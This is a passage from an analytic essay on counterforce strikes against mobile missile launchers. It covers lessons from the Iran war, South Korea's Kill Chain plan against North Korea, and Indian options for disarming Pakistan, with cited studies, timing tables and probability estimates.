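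Middle East Forum's *Hunt the Archer, Not the Arrow* argues that suppression can be a victory without confirmed kills, because crews who have to hide fire less often and less accurately. That is reasonable for a conventional war. American officials said Iranian missile attacks had fallen by about 90 per cent, and if half the launchers were still intact, the average surviving launcher was firing at about a fifth of its earlier rate. But a nuclear crew that hides for three weeks and then fires has still retaliated. Burying a launcher also only delays its use, unless the attacker can keep the entrance shut until the war ends.

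Delaying a nuclear force's launch could still defeat it if nobody remained to give the order. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but Iran kept firing missiles. According to Missile Matters, small units were probably following pre-authorised plans and sometimes acting on their own initiative. A nuclear state could get the same resilience through pre-delegation, which authorises commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with the leadership, but this has obvious dangers.

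### A surprise attack could do better

An attacker that planned only to disarm its opponent could probably achieve more in the first hours than the attackers did in either campaign. Before the June 2025 war, Israel reportedly built a secret drone base inside Iran and used it to hit launchers near Tehran as the war began. Iran had claimed to have a plan for an immediate counterstrike with hundreds of ballistic missiles. About six hours after the first Israeli strikes, it launched over 100 drones instead. Parry, Carl and Ganzeveld (2025), in *Iran Update Special Edition*, attribute this mainly to the loss of launchers, and think the killing of senior commanders may also have contributed.

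Israel could have struck the missile force even harder. Janes found it curious that Israel initially left some missile bases alone while hitting targets that seemed less urgent. Many launchers were still in those bases, and the FPRI study of the June war concluded that the missile cities failed because Iran had not dispersed its launchers early enough. An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons would have a better chance of destroying everything at each base.

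Evidence from the opening of the 2026 war is harder to interpret because reports conflict. In Jewish News' *Half of Iran's missile launchers destroyed in first 24 hours* (2026), an Israeli military official said the attackers had destroyed about 200 launchers in a day. But Kurdistan24's *Israeli Strikes Halve Iran's Ballistic Missile Launchers, The New York Times Reports* (2026) attributed the same 200 to all Israeli strikes since June 2025. Even if the attackers did destroy 200 launchers in a day, Iran still fired 428 missiles that day.

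An attacker also can't easily combine surprise with the kind of surveillance that made the later hunt work, because dozens of large drones can't circle over another country's missile bases before a war without alerting it. In the first hours, the attacker therefore has to rely on satellites, spies and whatever it has smuggled in. These blunted Iran's first response in 2025, but Iran still fired salvos of 40 to 50 missiles several days into the war.

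### Which conditions apply elsewhere

Iran's lack of working air defences matters most. American drones could fly deep inside the country only because the United States controlled the air, and FPRI notes that even Yemen's scattered and badly operated defences could threaten such aircraft. Against a country that could keep drones out, the attacker would have to rely much more on satellites, which observe an area only while passing over it. FPRI considers the Israeli method infeasible against China, but thinks North Korea's air defences are as bad as Iran's or worse. It also thinks the war has probably made North Korea more inclined to disperse early and fire first.

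Iran's size and terrain helped it hide its launchers, since the country is about three times as large as France and has plenty of mountains to tunnel into. But many of its missiles could reach Tel Aviv only from the west of the country, so Israel could concentrate its search there. A state whose missiles have long enough range can hide launchers anywhere in its territory, though a small state may not have much territory.

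Israel's intelligence on Iran was exceptional, and other attackers may not be able to match it. Israel killed a top Iranian commander on the first night of the June 2025 war and his replacement four days later. An opponent with such access would probably also know where launchers were stored and which routes they used. Missile Matters argues that this knowledge did much to make the hunt possible. A government can't easily tell before a war whether its opponent has similar access.

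Warning and readiness would differ most between countries and between crises. A force that keeps its launchers in known garages is as exposed to a surprise attack as Iran was, and launching a missile reveals the launcher's position in any country. But a government with a few days' notice could scatter its launchers. Solid-fuel missiles also avoid the slow fuelling that Jonathan Ruhe of JINSA, in the Financial Times' *How Iran Keeps Firing Missiles Under Bombardment*, cites as a weakness of Iran's mobile launchers.

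Few attackers could mount a campaign on this scale. The United States used about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles and more than 1,000 Tomahawks against Iran, but American intelligence judged in May that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers.

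## North Korea's missiles and plans to strike them first

South Korea has spent more than a decade preparing to destroy North Korean missiles with conventional weapons before launch, under a plan called Kill Chain. The task resembles the missile hunt over Iran, except that North Korea's missiles can carry nuclear warheads. Based on published figures, Kill Chain could greatly reduce a North Korean attack, but it probably couldn't stop a well-trained crew from firing a solid-fuel missile at the start of a war.

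### The target list

In *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (2021), Bowers and Hiim examined whether South Korea could carry out the plan without American help. They cite South Korean lawmakers who estimated in 2016 that the North had up to 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles, most of them nuclear-capable. The force has grown since then. According to the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk, Kim Jong Un delivered 250 launchers for the short-range Hwasong-11D missile to front-line units at a ceremony in August 2024. Each launcher holds four missiles, so together they could carry 1,000. Some of those launchers may still lack missiles or trained crews, but an attacker can't assume so.

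North Korea has too few nuclear warheads to arm most of these launchers, but South Korea couldn't tell which ones had them and would have to target them all. According to a South Korean news report cited by Bowers and Hiim, the South's military aimed to have more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, enough in theory to destroy 70 per cent of the North's long-range artillery and missiles within 24 hours.

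Suppose 50 launchers each carry one nuclear missile, and South Korea destroys 70 per cent of them before they fire. Fifteen survive. If missile defences let through one missile in nine, as Israel's did in June 2025, there is still an 83 per cent chance that at least one nuclear warhead gets through.

North Korea's intercontinental missiles threaten the United States more than South Korea. Their launchers are much larger, so they can use fewer roads and tunnels. Published counts of these launchers differ.

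North Korea has also built thousands of hardened underground shelters, according to Bowers and Hiim. The government has never acknowledged some of its missile bases. Researchers have used satellite images to find at least one of these, at Sino-ri. Software trained on known bases could look for similar tunnel entrances and access roads elsewhere, but it would be less likely to find a small shelter that looked like a mine or a farm building.

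### Less to see, and less time to see it

To fire an old Scud-type missile, a crew needs tankers of fuel and oxidiser as well as the launcher. They must pump in both liquids and check the missile before launch. CSIS cites Soviet military writings according to which fuelling alone took about an hour for early Scuds, on which two North Korean missiles are based. The Chinese DF-3, a larger liquid-fuel missile, took at least two hours to prepare.

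The tankers and fuelling crews also reveal that a launch is coming. South Korean and American forces have detected preparations for intercontinental missile launches by watching for these vehicles and crews, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea's latest weapons test aims to undermine kill chain system* (2022).

A solid-fuel missile leaves the factory with its propellant inside, so the crew can keep it ready in a shelter, drive it out without fuel trucks, raise it and fire. CSIS reports that the Soviet Tochka, the basis for North Korea's KN-02, can move and fire in about 16 minutes. In 2018 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that North Korea could launch a ballistic missile in about 12 minutes.

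Crews can also save time without changing the fuel. According to later reports cited by CSIS, Iraqi crews could prepare a Scud in under half an hour. A crew that fuelled its missile inside a tunnel would spend even less time in the open, though the liquid propellants are toxic and corrosive.

### Kill Chain and its two companions

Under Kill Chain, the first part of its "three-axis" defence against the North's missiles, South Korea would strike the missiles and their supporting facilities if an attack looked imminent. CFR's *South Korea’s Revitalized “Three-Axis” System* gives the goal as under 30 minutes to detect, identify, decide and strike.

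Korea Air and Missile Defense would then try to intercept whatever North Korea managed to launch. Bowers and Hiim calculate that if South Korea detected a short-range missile only at launch, its defences would have less than six minutes to react. In 2018 those defences could protect only strategic targets in Seoul and key air bases. South Korea has since added more interceptors, including a new system. *S. Korea deploys next-generation missile defense system as N. Korean threat escalates* (Jhoo, 2026) reported its deployment in August. But Park (2026), in *South Korea’s missile defense push raises new questions over wartime stocks*, questions whether the country could replace interceptors fast enough in a long war while its factories also fill foreign orders.

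The last axis is Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, a plan to answer a North Korean attack by killing the country's leaders and destroying their headquarters. South Korea announced it in 2016, after the North's fifth nuclear test. According to CSIS, this plan is meant to bring about regime change, while Kill Chain is not. North Korea would find it hard to tell which one had begun, because both use many of the same missiles.

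South Korea created a Strategic Command in 2024 to run all three. The country wants to expand Kill Chain into what The Korea Times (2023) calls a "Kill Web", which would add cyber operations and electronic warfare to stop a missile before launch. The Kill Web would also let officers change targets during an operation instead of following a fixed sequence.

### Satellites, missiles and military AI

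South Korea now has five large reconnaissance satellites of its own. One carries optical and infrared cameras, and the other four carry radar that works at night and through cloud. The fifth went up in November 2025 (Majumdar, *South Korea launches fifth reconnaissance satellite*), about three years later than first planned. *3 military systems to counter N. Korea* (Jun, 2016) gave the original schedule as 2021 to 2022.

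South Korea's five reconnaissance satellites can together observe a chosen target about every two hours, according to Asia Business Daily's *Currently 3 satellites, securing up to 5 reconnaissance satellites by next year*. Hanwha Systems, which built the radar, gave a figure of four to six observations a day, though it may have meant per satellite. Neither figure means that South Korea photographs all of North Korea that often, because someone still has to choose where the satellites look.

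South Korea's military wants to cut the gap to less than 30 minutes by the early 2030s. Daum's *South Korea's first reconnaissance satellite approved to combat North* describes a plan for at least five more medium or large satellites and 30 very small ones. The dates may slip again. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch military satellites aboard homegrown Nuri rocket in 2031* (2026) reports that four optical microsatellites will not launch until 2031. The military is also developing a solid-fuel rocket to launch small radar satellites at short notice, according to Space Daily's *South Korea's military built a solid-fuel rocket* (2026).

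South Korea has many weapons that can reach the North. Its Hyunmoo ballistic missiles fly up to about 800 kilometres and its cruise missiles up to 1,500. It bought 260 Taurus air-launched cruise missiles, but Bowers and Hiim estimate that it could use only 86 in a first strike, because about 43 of its 59 F-15K aircraft would be available and each carries two. It tested its first hypersonic glide vehicle in October 2026 (Park 2026, *South Korea tests hypersonic missile for first time, weeks after North*).

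There is much less public evidence that Kill Chain uses AI. *Defense Innovation 4.0*, from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, sets the goal of an "intelligent" three-axis system based on AI. But *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) reported that the first of five planned research centres opened only in October 2026, and it trains robots for jobs such as clearing mines. The centres for command and control and for automatic target recognition have not opened yet. Classified programmes may be further ahead.

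South Korea still relies heavily on American intelligence. According to CFR, American reconnaissance aircraft do most of the aerial surveillance of the North. American satellites also contribute. Washington's control over intelligence was partly deliberate. Brad Roberts, a Pentagon official at the time, told Bowers and Hiim that Washington had insisted on keeping it because American officials feared that South Korea could draw them into a war. The United States also has Patriot and longer-range THAAD interceptors in South Korea.

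An American general would also command the combined US and South Korean forces in wartime. South Korea wants to take over that role sooner, and in October 2026 a South Korean defence official complained that the Americans kept changing the conditions for the transfer (Park, 2026, *‘Moving goalposts’ could make OPCON transfer impossible, Seoul official warns*).

### One launcher against the clock

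Suppose a KN-02-type launcher leaves a tunnel that South Korea already watches by satellite. The crew needs 16 minutes to reach its firing point and launch.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher in the open before firing | 16 minutes | CSIS, for the Tochka |
| Gap between satellite images | 120 minutes now; 30 in the early 2030s | Asia Business Daily; Daum |
| Sending the image down and reading it | 10 minutes for analysts; 1 minute with software | Assumption |
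| Decision to strike | 5 minutes | Assumption |
| Firing a missile already on alert | 2 minutes | Assumption |
| Missile flight | 6 minutes | Bowers and Hiim, for 500 km |

If a satellite passes just as the launcher comes out and software reads the image, the South Korean missile lands 14 minutes later, two minutes before the launcher fires. If the satellite passes three minutes after the launcher comes out, the missile lands a minute too late. If analysts read the image instead, the strike takes 23 minutes, and the launcher will have fired even if the satellite passed just as it came out.

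The next table gives the chance of hitting a launcher before it fires if the crew comes out at a random moment. It assumes that satellite passes are evenly spaced, the launcher is correctly recognised, and South Korea's missile hits what it is aimed at. The first row adds 15 minutes of other preparation to the hour of fuelling.

| Launcher and time in the open | Images every 2 hours, analysts | Images every 2 hours, software | Images every 30 minutes, software |
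|---|---|---|---|
| Scud, slow crew: 75 minutes | 43% | 51% | 100% |
| Scud, fast crew: 30 minutes | 6% | 13% | 53% |
| Solid fuel: 16 minutes | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Solid fuel: 12 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On these numbers, it is reasonable to worry that solid-fuel missiles would upset Kill Chain, at least for the shorter-range ones. Han Kwon-hee of the Korea Association of Defence Industry Studies, quoted by AFP on SpaceWar, called the fuelling delay the whole premise of the system. South Korea's defence ministry dismissed the same fear about a solid-fuel intercontinental missile as "excessive worry", according to another AFP report on SpaceWar.

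Real crews could also do better than chance, because satellites follow predictable orbits and a crew could come out just after one had passed. Even the slow Scud crew could then prepare and fire within a two-hour gap between passes.

Faster image reading helps most against launchers that were already fairly easy to catch. For the 16-minute launcher, most of the remaining delay comes from the decision to strike and the missile's flight. If South Korea cut the decision from five minutes to one, its chance of catching that launcher with half-hourly images would rise from 7 to 20 per cent. AI might therefore increase the pressure on a president to decide quickly or to approve strikes in advance.

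A launcher leaving a tunnel is poor evidence of an attack. According to *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense* (Yi, 2026), North Korea carried out 16 ballistic missile launches in 2026 up to 12 October. Most presumably began with a launcher driving into the open. A policy of striking whenever a crew prepared to fire could have started a war on any of those days. CFR notes that a lawful pre-emptive strike would need clear evidence of an imminent attack, and such evidence is more likely to come from intercepted orders or unusual activity across many bases than from an image of one launcher.

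Aircraft overhead would improve the odds of hitting a launcher far more than faster software would. If a drone or stealth fighter could watch the tunnel mouth constantly, there would be no gap between images. A strike would then take seven minutes, with one to recognise the launcher, five to decide and one for the bomb to fall. That is fast enough to hit even the 12-minute launcher, and once a war had begun, commanders might not need the five minutes to decide. Kill Chain would therefore work much better in the second week of a war, with North Korea's air defences gone, than in the first 15 minutes, but North Korea could use its nuclear weapons before that second week.

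### The case for being able to strike first

Advocates want South Korea to be able to strike first because they fear that the United States might not come to its aid. In *How South Korea can deter North Korea’s nuclear gambit*, Ju Hyung Kim describes two American tabletop exercises in which North Korea used tactical nuclear weapons against the South and the United States did not respond with nuclear weapons. Because South Korea has none of its own, he wants it to be able to interrupt a nuclear attack by conventional means once intelligence confirms that a launch is imminent.

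Ju Hyung Kim proposes striking mainly the North's leaders and nuclear command posts, which avoids having to find 250 launchers in a few minutes. He argues that North Korea's air defences are old and clustered, and that F-35A stealth fighters could approach Pyongyang over the sea to the west while jammers and decoys confused the radar. Frigates could also fire cruise missiles along the Taedong River. The Foreign Policy Research Institute supports his argument by rating those defences poorly, and RAND's estimate that about 44 aircraft could keep North Korea covered is close to South Korea's first order of 40 F-35As. However, RAND assumed that somebody else had already found the launcher, and flying over North Korea before a war would risk starting one.

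South Korea's ability to strike North Korea's missiles first might deter the North even if such a strike would probably fail. Bowers and Hiim call this ability "minimally credible" because Kim Jong Un would have to consider the small chance that a disarming strike would succeed. South Korea's missiles would also give it some protection if it lost the United States as an ally and decided to build nuclear weapons, and they could later carry the warheads.

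Other Korean supporters want to keep the Americans closely involved. Cha and Yang (2023) argue in *3축체계의 발전 방향*, a paper for the Asan Institute in Seoul, that the three axes must be ready for immediate use, but that South Korea should think of them as allied forces rather than purely independent ones.

American support has been more cautious. Washington removed its limits on the weight of South Korean warheads in 2017 and ended its remaining restrictions on the country's missiles in 2021. War on the Rocks' *Navigating South Korea's Plan for Preemption* explains that the Biden administration still wanted to link the new Strategic Command closely to the combined command, partly so that South Korea could not escalate on its own. Lieber and Press's case for counterforce rests largely on American sensors and weapons, not South Korean ones.

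### The case against

Bowers and Hiim think South Korea would struggle even to keep its forces ready. It would have to hold aircraft on constant alert, which wears out crews and machines, and perhaps only 30 per cent of its navy could deploy at a time. North Korea would probably answer a first strike by shelling Seoul, so South Korea would have to attack the artillery while hunting the missiles. It would also have to hold back some weapons to use against North Korea's leadership.

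They also expected North Korea to keep finding ways around the plan, since building more nuclear missiles is easier and cheaper than building conventional forces to stop them. To deter North Korea, South Korea has to reveal capabilities that North Korea can then study. Seoul's planned spending on the system rose from about $7 billion for 2016–20 to about $28 billion for 2020–24. In roughly the same period, North Korea moved much of its force to solid fuel, which removed the fueling delay that Kill Chain relied on.

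Their greatest concern was crisis stability, which is high when neither side in a crisis has reason to fear an attack or to strike first. North Korea might wrongly conclude that an attack was coming and fire its missiles before it lost them. South Korea couldn't easily convince the North that strikes on hundreds of military sites had a limited aim. Threats to kill the leadership increase the danger, because leaders who expect to die have little reason to hold back and may avoid communicating for fear of revealing where they are.

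Panda (2022), in *South Korea's "Decapitation" Strategy Against North Korea Has More Risks Than Benefits*, adds that South Korea might not know where Kim Jong Un was. The United States tried and failed to kill Saddam Hussein at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A failed attempt on Kim, or an ordinary strike on a bunker he happened to be near, could persuade him to use nuclear weapons in a conflict that would otherwise stay limited. Panda would prefer that South Korea use its sensors and missiles against North Korean launchers, and harden or hide its own targets.

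South Korea's newest missiles make these concerns more pressing. In 2024 the country built nine concrete blockhouses at three sites near Seoul, with room for 304 short-range KTSSM missiles, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk. The blockhouses are above ground and close together. The blog calculates that one North Korean missile with a 10-kiloton warhead would have a more than 99 per cent chance of destroying all three at a site. Three warheads could destroy about 300 missiles, which gives South Korea a strong reason to fire the missiles early.

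According to the blog, South Korea most likely intends to use these missiles pre-emptively. Shin Seung-ki, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, denies this and says they are for use after deterrence fails. The missiles may be meant mainly for North Korean artillery, which is within the basic version's range of 180 kilometres. But as the blog points out, North Korea can't be sure what the blockhouses contain, and a longer-range version could reach Pyongyang. Whatever South Korea intends, buildings this exposed would be of little use after a nuclear attack.

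### How North Korea has responded

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on the use of its nuclear weapons. It gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over them, but if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The law also allows nuclear use if North Korea judges that a nuclear or conventional attack on its leadership or nuclear command is imminent. With these provisions, North Korea responded directly to the idea of preventing a launch by killing Kim.

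The law doesn't specify how automatic retaliation would work. Commanders might have sealed orders to fire if they lost contact with Pyongyang, a form of pre-delegation. Panda had warned a month earlier that threats against Kim Jong Un would encourage him to delegate authority, at least during a crisis, despite the danger to his own control. The law may also be mostly a threat, with no working procedure behind it. An attacker would have to be very confident that no such procedure existed before relying on a strike against the leadership.

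North Korea carried out 16 ballistic missile launches by mid-October 2026, compared with six in all of 2025 and 12 in 2024. It has also diversified the weapons it fires and where it fires them from. Yi lists hypersonic missiles, large rockets and a missile with a claimed cluster warhead. Yi also lists cruise missile tests on seven occasions, some from two new destroyers and the latest supposedly from a submarine. An exercise in September combined ballistic and cruise missiles with rockets and attack drones, a mixture that could overload South Korea's defences. In May North Korea claimed to have tested cruise missiles with AI-assisted guidance.

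North Korea's own descriptions of the tests should be read with some caution. It said a missile launched on 3 October flew about 1,000 kilometres, while Japan estimated about 680. The tests are also better evidence of whether the missiles would get through than of whether the launchers would survive. The extra launchers and the solid fuel matter more for survival.

These developments fit Bowers and Hiim's prediction, although North Korea would have had good reasons to build such weapons anyway. It has long feared an American attack, and any army would prefer missiles that are quicker to fire.

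### Two readings of the Iran war

American analysts disagree about what North Korea will have learned from the Iran war. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* treats the war as a warning. It predicts that North Korea will assume it will lose control of its airspace and will do more to protect its launchers, with more decoys and many smaller bunkers in place of a few large ones. KEI's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* argues that Iran's survival vindicated North Korea's tunnels and dispersed missiles. It predicts that North Korea will dig deeper tunnels with more hidden entrances.

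Timing may explain part of the difference. 38 North published in the early weeks of the war, when Israel was claiming rapid success against the launchers. KEI's article appeared later, after Iran had kept firing for weeks and while it was digging out its tunnels. Those events support KEI on whether launchers can survive underground. But a blocked entrance still delays retaliation, so 38 North has the better argument about the size of the bunkers. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each site, independently of the others, it has a 35 per cent chance of blocking all of 10 large tunnels, but only about a 0.003 per cent chance of blocking all of 100 small bunkers.

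KEI sees a greater weakness in North Korea's command. Iran's regional commanders kept fighting after the supreme leader's death, and the Revolutionary Guards could take over much of the state. In North Korea, all authority comes from Kim Jong Un, and KEI doubts he would give up total control of the military. 38 North thinks he had probably already begun updating plans for units that lose contact with headquarters. KEI also warns that the war may lead him to use nuclear weapons earlier, before an air campaign has worn down his forces.

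Dispersing launchers earlier would help North Korea with several of these problems. The United States took about a month to assemble its forces before attacking Iran, and 38 North expects North Korea to treat any similar build-up as a possible prelude to war. North Korea might then immediately send launchers into the field, where most would be much harder to find than in their bases. South Korea and the United States could mistake this for preparation for an attack, and Kill Chain calls for a strike when a North Korean attack looks imminent.

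## India, Pakistan and the temptation to strike nuclear forces

Pakistan faces much the same choice as North Korea about when to send its launchers into the field, but its likely attacker, India, has nuclear weapons of its own. Several senior Indians have argued that India should be able to destroy Pakistan's long-range nuclear forces in a crisis, perhaps before Pakistan fires anything. India probably couldn't do this once the launchers had dispersed. It would have a much better chance while they were still in their garrisons, which gives Pakistan a reason to move them early.

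### Garrisons, depots and runways

Satellite images suggest that Pakistan has at least six missile bases with a possible nuclear role (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, 2025). The total may be eight or nine, with four or five near the Indian border for shorter-range missiles and the rest farther inland. These numbers are uncertain because Pakistan publishes almost nothing about its nuclear units, and images of a garage don't show whether the launcher inside would carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

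An attacker doesn't need AI to find Pakistan's known bases, because outside researchers have already found them in commercial satellite images. At Pano Aqil, in the southern province of Sindh, nine garages inside a double fence could hold about 50 vehicles, though some of these are probably support lorries. At Akro, near Hyderabad, six garages seem to have room for 12 launchers, and older images show an underground complex being built beneath them.

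If all of Pakistan's launchers were in six known garrisons, and India had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each garrison, it would have a 74 per cent chance of destroying all six. Once the launchers had dispersed, India would have to find up to 126 separate targets. But if Pakistan has nine garrisons and India knows of only six, destroying all six would still leave three.

An attack on the garrisons might also miss the warheads, which are in central storage according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of Pakistan's missile development complex, said in 2013 that each warhead was kept in three or four parts, each at a different location, and that staff would assemble it only when they needed to launch it. If that is still true, an attacker could in principle disable the whole arsenal by destroying every store of one essential part.

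India would have to know which storage sites held launchers. Kristensen and colleagues count at least ten entrances to an underground storage area in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha. The American political scientists Clary and Narang point out in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019) that such a site could hold dozens of launchers or none. India might have to hit each entrance separately, and could use up many of its warheads on empty tunnels.

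Pakistan's nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft have two main bases, Masroor near Karachi and Rafiqui in Punjab, and their bombs are probably stored elsewhere. In a crisis the aircraft would spread out. Clary and Narang count at least 35 runways that are long enough for them and another 43 that might be, and Pakistani pilots also practise operating from motorways. Even moving aircraft within a base helps. An old American study found that parking bombers along the edge of an airfield reduced the share lost to a 40-kiloton explosion from 80 to 22 per cent.

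### Three minutes from the border

Khuzdar, the known Pakistani garrison farthest from India, is only 295 kilometres from the border, according to FAS's *Global Risk*. By comparison, Israeli aircraft had to fly more than 1,000 kilometres to hunt Iran's launchers.

The table shows how this affects the search area. In this scenario, India fires a missile from 100 kilometres inside its own territory, and the missile travels at about one kilometre a second, roughly the speed of India's BrahMos cruise missile. At the moment of firing, a Pakistani launcher drives out of the garrison at 40 km/h, and India then loses sight of it.

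| Garrison | Distance from the border | Missile flight time | Area the launcher could be in on impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujranwala | 60 km | 2.7 minutes | 10 square km |
| Pano Aqil | 85 km | 3.1 minutes | 13 square km |
| Akro | 145 km | 4.1 minutes | 23 square km |
| Khuzdar | 295 km | 6.6 minutes | 60 square km |

The original 300-kilometre BrahMos could not reach Khuzdar from that firing point, but longer-range versions could.

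A conventional missile would still need a seeker or a drone to find the launcher inside these circles, but a nuclear one might not. A 20-kiloton airburst would wreck ordinary buildings, and probably a launcher, within almost 2 kilometres, an area of about 11 square kilometres. That area would cover the circle at Gujranwala but less than a fifth of the one at Khuzdar. Clary and Narang expect that India would have to use nuclear weapons for a disarming strike, partly because a large blast makes up for imprecise intelligence.

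This advantage disappears quickly if India hesitates. If it took another ten minutes to decide, the launcher from Gujranwala could be anywhere within about 220 square kilometres, and India would need at least 20 such weapons to cover that area.

Pakistan's shape also brings its whole territory within reach of Indian drones. In 2003 India's best drone had a range of 300 kilometres, too short to reach most of the western province of Balochistan. By 2018 its Israeli-made Herons could fly 1,000 kilometres. Clary and Narang describe how a single drone with a radar that detects moving vehicles could circle a suspected depot, spot any that drove out and take a detailed radar image of them. Pakistan could station anti-aircraft missiles nearby, but India might then infer that the site was worth watching.

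Pakistan, however, has fighters and Chinese-made missiles that can shoot down a Heron. RAND's geometry implied that covering the whole country would take about 80 aircraft constantly on patrol. Pakistan can also build lorries as cheap decoys, because a mobile launcher is, in the RAND analysts' words, "little more than a dressed-up tractor-trailer rig".

### Why India might want to disarm Pakistan

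Clary and Narang start with India's failure since the late 1980s to deter attacks by militants whom it accuses Pakistan of backing. India has the stronger conventional forces, but using them in a large reprisal could lead to nuclear war. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the army mobilised so slowly that foreign governments had time to talk India out of a reprisal. The army then planned quicker, limited attacks, an approach known as Cold Start, but the government thought even these too dangerous when terrorists killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, which it could use against invading troops.

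India officially threatens massive retaliation for any nuclear attack on its territory or forces, which most outsiders take to mean destroying cities. Clary and Narang doubt that an Indian leader would kill millions of civilians because Pakistan had hit an Indian tank column on Pakistani soil. A small nuclear reply would leave Pakistan able to destroy Indian cities. Clary and Narang argue that some Indian officials would therefore prefer a massive strike on Pakistan's long-range nuclear weapons, which the two estimate at perhaps several dozen. India could then use its stronger army without fear of losing Delhi. They think India still plans to retaliate against China after an attack, since China's arsenal would be extremely difficult to destroy.

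Their evidence begins with statements by Indian officials. In 2000 Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee warned Pakistan not to expect India to wait for a bomb to fall. In 2012 a group that included a former commander of India's nuclear forces proposed treating an enemy's preparation of its warheads for use as the start of a nuclear attack. In 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked why India should bind itself to no first use, though he said he was speaking for himself.

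The most important evidence comes from Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser who had overseen the arsenal. In his 2016 book *Choices*, he described a "gray area" in which India might strike first if it were certain that an enemy was about to launch. He also wrote that Pakistani use of battlefield nuclear weapons would free India to carry out a "comprehensive first strike". Lieutenant General B.S. Nagal, a former commander of the nuclear forces, went further. In 2019 he called for day-and-night, all-weather surveillance to detect, identify, track and destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons, steps that closely match the targeting cycle.

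Clary and Narang report that India had developed missiles more accurate than it would need to hit a city, and was working on missiles that carry several warheads and on defences against ballistic missiles. It had also started to seal some missiles in canisters, probably with their warheads attached. Former officers told Clary and Narang that India kept part of its force ready to fire within seconds or minutes, although most analysts had assumed it would take hours.

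They expected the consequences to be bad even if India never acquired a workable option for striking Pakistan's nuclear forces. Pakistan would build more warheads and decoys, send weapons to sea and move them around more often, which is a risk in a country where militants have attacked military bases. Each government would also have a reason to fire first in a crisis, because Pakistan could lose its weapons by waiting and India could lose its chance to destroy them.

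### No first use, and too many targets

India's declared policy, set out in its 2003 doctrine, limits nuclear weapons to retaliation. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, writes that India sees nuclear weapons as a way to deter nuclear threats, not to fight wars, and that its conventional strength gives it a clear interest in keeping any conflict non-nuclear. Sood is a former Indian diplomat and can be expected to defend Indian policy, but the point about conventional strength is a good one. Menon also concluded that no first use served India's interests.

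Many of the statements came from retired officials. Clary and Narang reply that the government had several chances to reject these views and never did, and that it would not need to change its doctrine if it already interpreted the doctrine as allowing pre-emption. But failing to contradict retired officials is weak evidence of a plan to attack. Together, the statements and the new weapons show that influential Indians wanted the option of pre-emption and that India was becoming more capable of carrying it out. Pakistan's planners can't safely assume that India would never use that option.

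The weapons have other explanations. Satellites serve many purposes, and missiles with several warheads make sense against China. Clary and Narang considered whether India's scientists had built what they could, with little political direction. They rejected this mainly because they thought a poor country would not keep paying for such precise weapons without a strategic purpose. That isn't fully convincing, since they also concede that Indian politicians and bureaucrats often lack expertise in defence. They thought it possible but unlikely that officials were bluffing to make Pakistan overspend.

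Clary and Narang are themselves sceptical that a disarming strike would work. They thought India might locate a large fraction of Pakistan's long-range arsenal, but probably not all of it. Recognition software has improved since they wrote, but it helps mainly with finding launchers on the move, and most launchers would be parked.

India could try to make up for this with missile defence. Clary and Narang imagine a strike that destroys 90 per cent of Pakistan's strategic weapons and leaves perhaps five missiles. If Indian defences had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, they would have a 33 per cent chance of stopping all five. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all five, they would need about a 98 per cent chance of stopping each one. India's defence research organisation has claimed 99.8 per cent for its own system, a figure Clary and Narang don't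 believe.

The aircraft would make the task larger. Clary and Narang estimate that India might need two warheads for each of Pakistan's 11 main air bases, 24 for other long runways and 43 for shorter ones. These 89 warheads are almost half of the 190 that India is now thought to have, and the total doesn't include any for missile launchers. India could leave some airfields alone and rely on its fighters to stop the bombers, but any bomber that got through could destroy a city.

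### Battlefield missiles and the pressure to delegate

The Nasr missile makes Pakistan's nuclear force harder to control. Its range is now 70 kilometres at most, so its crews would have to operate close to the fighting. An Indian armoured column advancing at 20 km/h could cover that distance in three and a half hours. Pakistan would therefore have to bring warheads forward and assemble them before it knew whether it needed them.

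In peacetime, Pakistan controls its nuclear weapons tightly. The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, decides on their use, and a military body called the Strategic Plans Division controls all their movements. But if bombing or jamming cut off a Nasr battery, its officers could lose their missiles while waiting for an order. Pre-delegating launch authority to them would prevent this, though a frightened or mistaken officer could then start a nuclear war. Pakistan has not announced any such arrangement, but it would have little reason to publicise one.

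An Indian disarming strike could make the problem worse. Clary and Narang expect India to strike Pakistan's long-range missiles first and leave the battlefield missiles for later, because the battlefield missiles can't reach major Indian cities. Nagal also favoured attacking the enemy's leadership and command system. If India did both, some of the weapons most likely to survive would be those held by officers near the front who had lost contact with Islamabad.

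Dispersal also increases the risk of theft, because a warhead on the road is harder to guard than one in a bunker. Kristensen and colleagues report that Pakistan's battlefield weapons raised American concern about nuclear security, and that the Pentagon reportedly drew up plans to seize the arsenal if the government lost control of it. American intelligence said in 2018 that Pakistan was improving its security.

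### What India has fielded since

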